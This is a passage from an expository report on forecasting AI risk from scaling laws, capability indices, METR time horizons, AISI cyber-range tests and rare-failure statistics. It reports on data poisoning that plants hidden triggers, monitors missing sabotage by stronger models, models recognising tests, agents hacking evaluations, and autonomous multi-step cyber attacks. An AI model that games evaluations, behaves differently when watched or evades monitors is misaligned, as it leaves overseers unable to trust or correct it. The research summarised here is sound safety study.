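Developers have since moved to more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for training. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes around six times less training compute each year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower figure of 3x, multiplies it by 1.5x for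 better hardware and 2.5x for rising investment, and rounds the result down to 10x a year. This is the growth rate of what the paper calls effective compute, the physical compute that would have produced the same result with the old algorithms. At that rate, effective compute would rise a thousandfold in three years.

### From prediction error to abilities

Users and people who worry about misuse both care whether a model can complete a task. Lower prediction error usually helps it do so, but the relationship isn't linear.

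If a task has 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Steady improvement on individual steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability to do the whole task. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps arise this way and smooth out when researchers give partial credit.

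This is only partly reassuring for risk forecasting. A cyber attack that fails at its last step may do little damage, so success on the whole task is often the measure that matters, and it can rise quickly. But a forecaster who measures success on each step may be able to predict the rise.

Some developers have predicted task scores this way. Meta's Llama 3 team first predicted how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers on a science test, then used an S-curve to convert that probability into a score (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). The predicted score was only slightly too low.

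Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that once performance on a task has begun to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. The study presents its forecasts as a minimum because it can't predict when models will start to make progress on tasks where they have shown none. This limitation matters for safety because the abilities that worry people most may be ones that today's models lack entirely. Genewein and colleagues likewise describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and cite cases where simple ones fail.

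### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, initially nearly 40, into one scale that covers a wider range of ability, much as exam boards compare students who sat different papers.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

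**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

A model whose capability (ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills on unusual problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

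Epoch AI estimates all these numbers at once, using only benchmark scores, not release dates or training compute. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores on this scale are meaningful.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, but warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

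If the index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 70 points in five years, nearly three times the distance from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. At the older pace of 8 points a year, it would gain 40. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the length of task that models could complete. By that measure, the 30-point gap between the two projections is about six doublings, or a factor of 64 in task length.

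There may also be no benchmarks left to measure such gains. In a toy model from the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* already reports a score of 98% on Tier 4.

Developers can also train towards well-known tests, so the index may overstate what their models can do elsewhere. In a November 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, the institute gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index. This matters for accident forecasts because customers may trust models with work that their benchmark scores wrongly suggest they can do.

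The index also tracks capability over time rather than against compute. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't easily plot capability against it. A forecast that converts compute into ECI points and then into risk has to assume that recent progress in algorithms will continue along with growth in chips.

### Scaling by reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

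The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from later stages. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers can also use more compute at inference by letting a model write more intermediate reasoning or try a problem several times.

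DeepSeek's reasoning models show the effect of both reinforcement learning and extra compute when answering. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which raised its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3 an ECI of 133 and the finished R1, released less than a month later, 140. That gain equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace and did not require a new pre-training run.

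Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to find a scaling law for this kind of training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). As compute increased, the success rate followed an S-curve up to a ceiling. Some choices in the training recipe changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. For their largest run, the team fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

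This result is useful for planning a training run but much less useful for forecasting 2031, because it extrapolates over only a doubling of compute and covers tasks whose answers a program can check. Nobody knows how high the ceiling would be for a much larger model, or for a job where success is hard to define.

The ECI trend suggests that reasoning models made a large difference. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier since September 2024. However, the non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the two groups differ in period as well as method. Part of the gain may also be a one-off, because developers went from using very little reinforcement learning to using a great deal. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute, it can't keep growing faster than their total compute.

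Inference scaling matters particularly for hosted models because customers can make them more capable after training by paying for more reasoning or more attempts. A safety test with a small budget can therefore miss what a well-funded attacker could do. But the host sees that spending and can limit it.

### Whether safety improves with scale

Several groups have run similar experiments on safety, and the results depend heavily on what they measured.

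The clearest bad news is that larger training sets may offer little protection against poisoned data, which an attacker plants so that a model learns a hidden behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that the attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents as the training set grows, rather than a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, gave larger models proportionally more clean text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The hidden behaviour, producing gibberish after a certain phrase, was harmless.

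About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the tested behaviour in models of every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the pattern holds for frontier models, attackers will need about the same number of documents as training sets grow, while defenders will have to search more text. One successful attack could also reach every customer of a hosted model. But the study didn't establish whether more harmful behaviours would be as easy to plant in pre-training, or whether they would survive a developer's later safety training.

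*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studied accidents by asking models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error that goes in the same direction each time, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper defines incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

The models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. As model size increased, incoherence fell on easy tasks but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The team concluded that when very capable AI fails on hard tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

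Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when random error falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The large model has twice the incoherence, 50% rather than 25%, but half the random error. Even when incoherence is high, a rare but consistent error can still do great damage.

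In cloud deployment, random errors are spread across users, and a provider can catch some of them by running a task twice and comparing the results. That helps less when an agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment. Every copy of a hosted model has the same systematic errors, so the same unusual request could cause the same failure for thousands of customers, and running the task twice would not reveal it.

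Evidence on safeguards is also mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were reliably harder to attack only if developers had trained them to resist attacks. Attackers still gained more from extra compute than defenders did in all the models studied, although the trend suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that giving reasoning models more compute to answer each prompt made many attacks, though not all, less likely to succeed.

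How well monitoring works may depend on the capability gap between the monitor and the model it watches. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had models of different strengths play games in which one tries to deceive or defeat the other. They rated general capability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. An overseer 400 points weaker than its opponent succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but about 10% when it had to find sabotaged code. Providers can save money by monitoring a large model with a small one. If they let the capability gap widen, safeguards could miss a larger share of failures even while both models improve.

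Developers' announcements are more positive. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows people's intentions. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. These are companies' statements about their own products. Successive models also differ in training methods and data as well as compute, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale.

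Better safety scores can mislead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. For example, a more knowledgeable model gives fewer false answers even if nobody has made it safer in other respects, and it also tends to know more about dangerous subjects. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. A more capable model might therefore behave better in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

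### Why there is no scaling law for harm

Nobody has published a tested scaling law that predicts harmful events from compute. Fitting one would require counts of harm for many models, along with values for every factor in the expected-events formula. Those factors change from year to year, so a curve fitted to the raw counts would reflect the period as much as the models. Some researchers have fitted power laws to rare failures, but these describe how the worst result grows with the number of requests rather than with compute.

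The forecast depends a lot on the choice of scaling law. For example, suppose the rate of missed failures fell like Hoffmann's reducible error, with an exponent of 0.15, while effective compute grew tenfold a year. The rate would fall by about 29% a year. If the number of uses grew 2.5-fold a year, the yearly number of missed failures would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, or 17-fold over five years.

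The ECI formula gives a much better result. For a model well above a benchmark's difficulty, a rise of 14 points divides the failure rate by about 3 if the slope is 0.08 and by about 19 if it is 0.21. The number of failures would then fall even as use grew 2.5-fold. But this assumes that people keep giving the models the same tasks. They give better models harder work, which moves the models back towards the middle of the S-curve. Rare failures may also have little to do with difficulty. Neither calculation is a forecast, and they differ even on whether the number of failures rises or falls.

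The fits also differ greatly in how far beyond their data anyone has tested them.

| Relationship | Data used for the fit | Largest test of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Main runs up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Chinchilla, about 190 times more compute |
| Score on a science test (Llama 3 team) | Runs up to 10^22 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times more |
| Prediction error of GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Runs with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | GPT-4, at least 10,000 times more |
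| Success after reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | First 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours, twice as much |
| Number of poisoned documents needed (Souly and colleagues) | About 4 × 10^19 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP | None beyond the fitted range |

A training run of 10^29 FLOP, the size projected for 2030, would use about 2,600 times as much compute as the largest Llama 3 model. Extrapolations across that large a range have worked for pre-training, so a forecast of prediction error for 2031 is reasonable if developers keep using similar methods. The same run would use about 5 million times as much compute as the largest run in the poisoning study, and safety results from small models need to be retested long before then. Forecasts for 2036 and 2046 would require even the pre-training laws to hold far beyond any tested range, and the disagreement over the floor on prediction error would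 start to matter.

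## Capability measurements over time: longer tasks and stronger cyber attacks

Researchers can also measure what each new model can do, without considering compute. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does something similar for cyber attacks. Both measures are much more closely related to harm than prediction error is, although passing a test isn't a harmful event. The newest models also pass almost everything in the older test suites.

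### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR keeps its results and a description of the method on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt more than a hundred tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

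METR then gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-curve to the results, which one can write as:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / H)^s)**

Task length is the time a human takes to complete the task. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and s determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR plots H for the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve, whose growth rate gives the doubling time of H.

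The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an agent can work alone, but when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. The human times are also for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than a colleague who knows the code.

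### The readings so far

METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimate from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
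| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from January. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

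METR now warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated" in a February progress report. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 100. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the top of that range is far less certain than the bottom.

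In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays reporting by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week roughly fits the trend. If the spring figure of 16 hours was right, doubling every four months would give 45 hours six months later. However, the two measurements use different tasks, and the earlier one was only a lower limit.

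### How the fitting period changes the forecast for 2031

The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. METR's January results gave 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. AISI's analysis of METR's data since late 2024, at an 80% success rate, gives 4.2 months, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. The next table starts each projection at 16 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

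| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after five years | Horizon after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 fit | 12,000 working years | 18 billion working years |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update, as relayed by Faisal | 830 working years | 87 million working years |
| 4 months | Models since late 2024, with Mythos Preview | 260 working years | 8.6 million working years |
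| 196 days | Models since 2019, January 2026 fit | 5 working years | 3,200 working years |
| 7 months | Models from 2019 to early 2025, original paper | 3 working years | 1,200 working years |

Two fits to the same January results therefore differ by a factor of more than 2,000 after five years. Even shortening the doubling time by less than a week, from seven months to 207 days, raises the five-year figure from 3.0 to 3.6 working years.

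Errors in the starting point matter much less. A 20% correction equals about a third of a doubling, or about five or six weeks at the recent pace. Even the full range from 5 to 66 hours spans less than four doublings, or about 15 months of progress.

The forecasts are still similar two years out. A 16-hour horizon would grow to about six months of work if it doubled every four months, and to about one month if it doubled every seven. The recent rate is probably the better guide over those two years, since the November reading hasn't fallen below it. It is a weaker guide for 2031, because part of the recent speed-up may come from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning.

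METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth hasn't yet slowed, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. That similarity also means we can't tell from a good exponential fit when growth will stop.

The larger numbers in the table also lose their meaning, because nobody can time a person on a 260-year task. Fifty-two people could do that much work in five years, but METR's definition excludes work that can easily be split among several people. By 2036 every row gives a task length that no human baseline could check, and by 2046 even the slowest-growing row gives more than 100 million working years.

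### What happens if compute slows down

Horizons and compute have both grown exponentially, so a slowdown in one might slow the other. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this connection. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic factor A. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which use a separate amount of compute E:

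**rate of change of A is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so algorithms end up improving λ/β times as fast as experimental compute grows.

The horizon and total research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this the team derives that the horizon follows a power law in effective compute, with an exponent γ. If training and experimental compute grow together:

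**growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

Their estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, which together give roughly 0.9. Compute and the horizon should therefore grow at nearly the same rate, as they did at OpenAI between 2018 and 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, say from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months, and a 16-hour horizon reaches only about eight working weeks after five years.

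Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only compute changes. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and the horizon levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

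They then used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the doublings they need fall in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

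The model doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems speed up research without more compute, which would make its delays too long. Adding human researchers to the model changes its results little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The projected dates have already proved too late. With a seven-month doubling time, GPT-5's original measurement of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 would have led to a 40-hour horizon around the start of 2028, but METR's reported 40-hour measurement came more than a year before that. Compute alone can't easily explain the difference. OpenAI's fleet, including the chips that serve customers, grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. Under the model's rule, that growth would give a doubling time of about six months, while METR's recent data imply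 four months or less. Something else sped up progress, and reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate.

The proportional rule may still hold once that boost runs out. If it does, and compute grows 16-fold to 100-fold over five years, a 16-hour horizon would lengthen to between six weeks and ten months of work. Both ends of that range are below the lowest five-year figure in the table.

### Reliability and unattended agents

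A customer who leaves an agent alone overnight needs it to succeed more than half the time. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of the 50% figure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliability at all, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at an 80% or 95% bar.

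This gap matters a lot for what people can safely delegate today but less for the trend, because METR finds that the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. If that continues, an 80% horizon that is a tenth as long as the other will reach the other's current length after a little over three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. But an 80% success rate is still poor for unattended work, because an agent that must complete four such tasks in a row will fail more often than not.

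METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could skew the result. The S-curve for Claude Opus 4.6 would put it at about 20 seconds. That is almost certainly too short, since models already succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, according to METR's 2025 summary of its paper. The curve describes the middle of the range well enough but can't be used to estimate rare failures, which matter most at a billion uses a day.

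Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Customers who learn which tasks it always completes can get a success rate much higher than 50%. Running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

### Real work is messier than the tests

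In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace workers or endanger people. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program scores every METR task, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. He also says that the group of people whose completion times serve as the human baseline is small and biased.

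METR thinks its human times are probably too long. If they are too long by the same factor for every task, the horizons are too long by that factor as well, but the doubling time doesn't change. The doubling time would be wrong only if the bias grew with task length, which is possible because long tasks give someone unfamiliar with the work more to learn. The absence of opponents and of serious consequences for mistakes in these tasks is a bigger problem for risk forecasts, since nearly every harmful event involves one or the other.

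OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

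Fitting an S-curve like METR's to these figures, with three and six hours as the midpoints, gives a 50% horizon that rises from a little under an hour in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. These estimates are very rough, especially at 80%, because each curve has only two points, but they suggest that agents are improving quickly at real work while becoming dependable much more slowly.

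The time horizon is also far shorter than a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. He adds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's staff know their own projects, so they probably get more done in an hour than METR's contractors do, but that is unlikely to explain a 33-fold difference.

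Ease of verification probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

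### AISI's cyber tests

Success at breaking into a computer is unusually easy to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, applies the time-horizon method to tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, for instance by reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results for old and new models are comparable. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

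In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, five years of growth would give a horizon of 48 hours at the older rate and 1,860 hours, nearly a working year, at the newer one. Three months of new data and analysis raised the five-year projection almost fortyfold.

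The February figure doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a new, faster trend.

AISI is also running out of hard tasks. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and all six once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, so the published figures are underestimates.

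To test models on longer attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

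Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three with a rate from about 7% to 65%, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. It is much clearer that both can sometimes complete the whole attack. They had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects that more tokens would have helped further.

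### From test results to harmful events

If a model's time horizon grows a hundredfold, the number of successful attacks may grow far less. Suppose an intrusion takes an expert 40 hours, and a model's results follow the S-curve for Claude Opus 4.6. The model succeeds about 33% of the time with a 12-hour horizon and about 88% of the time with a 1,200-hour horizon, which is less than three times as often. In the expected-events formula, this limits how much capability alone can raise the success rate of attacks that are already feasible. Most of the added danger would come from attacks that were previously too long to attempt and from people who lacked the skill to attempt any.

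Longer task horizons affect the risk of accidents mainly by changing what people delegate. A customer who trusts an agent with a week's work gives it more permissions and checks it less often. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish that work in a day, leaving less time to notice a mistake. Some agents also cheat when a task is hard. In some of the apparently successful runs on very long tasks in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agent had hacked the evaluation. Agents have since reached real systems, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

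AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. METR found that agents were significantly weaker at stealth and at predicting an opponent's behaviour, skills that an undefended network doesn't test.

Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack then survives all the steps about 19% of the time, and a 60% success rate falls to about 12%. With a 10% chance at each step, the success rate falls to about 2%. These probabilities are invented, and real alarms aren't independent, but the example illustrates how even modest monitoring adds up over a long attack. A more capable model might avoid some of the alarms or need fewer steps.

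Attackers can also try many targets. At a 12% success rate, attacks on twenty similar networks would yield two or three break-ins. A provider may close the account after the first few attempts, but only if the attacker is using a hosted model. The targets' defences will improve too, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding weaknesses. AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges. Repeated results from these defended ranges would be a much better basis for forecasting attacks in 2031 than another doubling on undefended networks.

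## Statistical forecasts of rare failures at large volumes of use

AISI needed only ten attempts to show that a model could complete a 32-step cyber attack, because the model succeeded in several of them. Most failures of a hosted model are far too rare to find in so few attempts. If a developer tests 1,000 requests and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly three million failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

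Since 2025, several teams have tried to narrow this gap with statistics. Most of their methods measure how close each tested request came to causing a failure and extrapolate from those measurements. These methods provide the most direct evidence on one term in the expected-events formula, the chance of failure per use.

### Elicitation probability

A language model normally draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same request sent 10,000 times can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, centres on a request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single output sampled for that request shows a specified behaviour.

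An ordinary test records only whether the model passes or fails. A model might pass on two requests whose elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion. The higher probability suggests that similar requests nobody has tried yet could elicit the failure.

Suppose users send n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

**worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ**

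**behaviour frequency = the share of requests with p above a threshold τ**

**aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)**

A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a harmful output. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the requests sent. Behaviour frequency counts the requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each request once. It can be high even if every request looks safe. If 10,000 requests each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the aggregate risk is 63%.

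Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk all depend heavily on the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Q(n) is their forecast of worst-query risk for n requests. To forecast behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) equals τ and take 1/n. To forecast aggregate risk, they draw n elicitation probabilities at random from the measured and extrapolated distribution and put them into the formula.

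### Extending the tail with a straight line

The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

**score = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero. The team ranks the test requests by score and takes the ten highest. For each of them, it estimates the share of all requests that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 requests, this share is about one in 1,000 for the top request and one in 100 for the tenth. Finally, it fits a straight line through the ten points:

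**ln(share of requests with a higher score) = a × score + b**

To forecast the worst of a million requests, one finds the score at which the line gives a share of one in a million, and converts that score back into a probability. The same line, written without scores, is a power law:

**−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)**

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold rise in volume.

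| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | −1.41 |
| 1 million | 0.065 | −1.00 |

In this example, k is about 0.18 and c is about 31. About one request in 2.6 million would have an elicitation probability above 10%. A million requests would produce about 1.3 harmful outputs on average. More than 90% of those outputs would come from requests rarer than one in 1,000, which a test of 1,000 requests would probably not contain.

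The argument for the straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expected this type because trying more requests resembles training a model for longer, and prediction error falls as a power of training compute. They present this reasoning as an intuition, and the main evidence for the line is that it fits the data.

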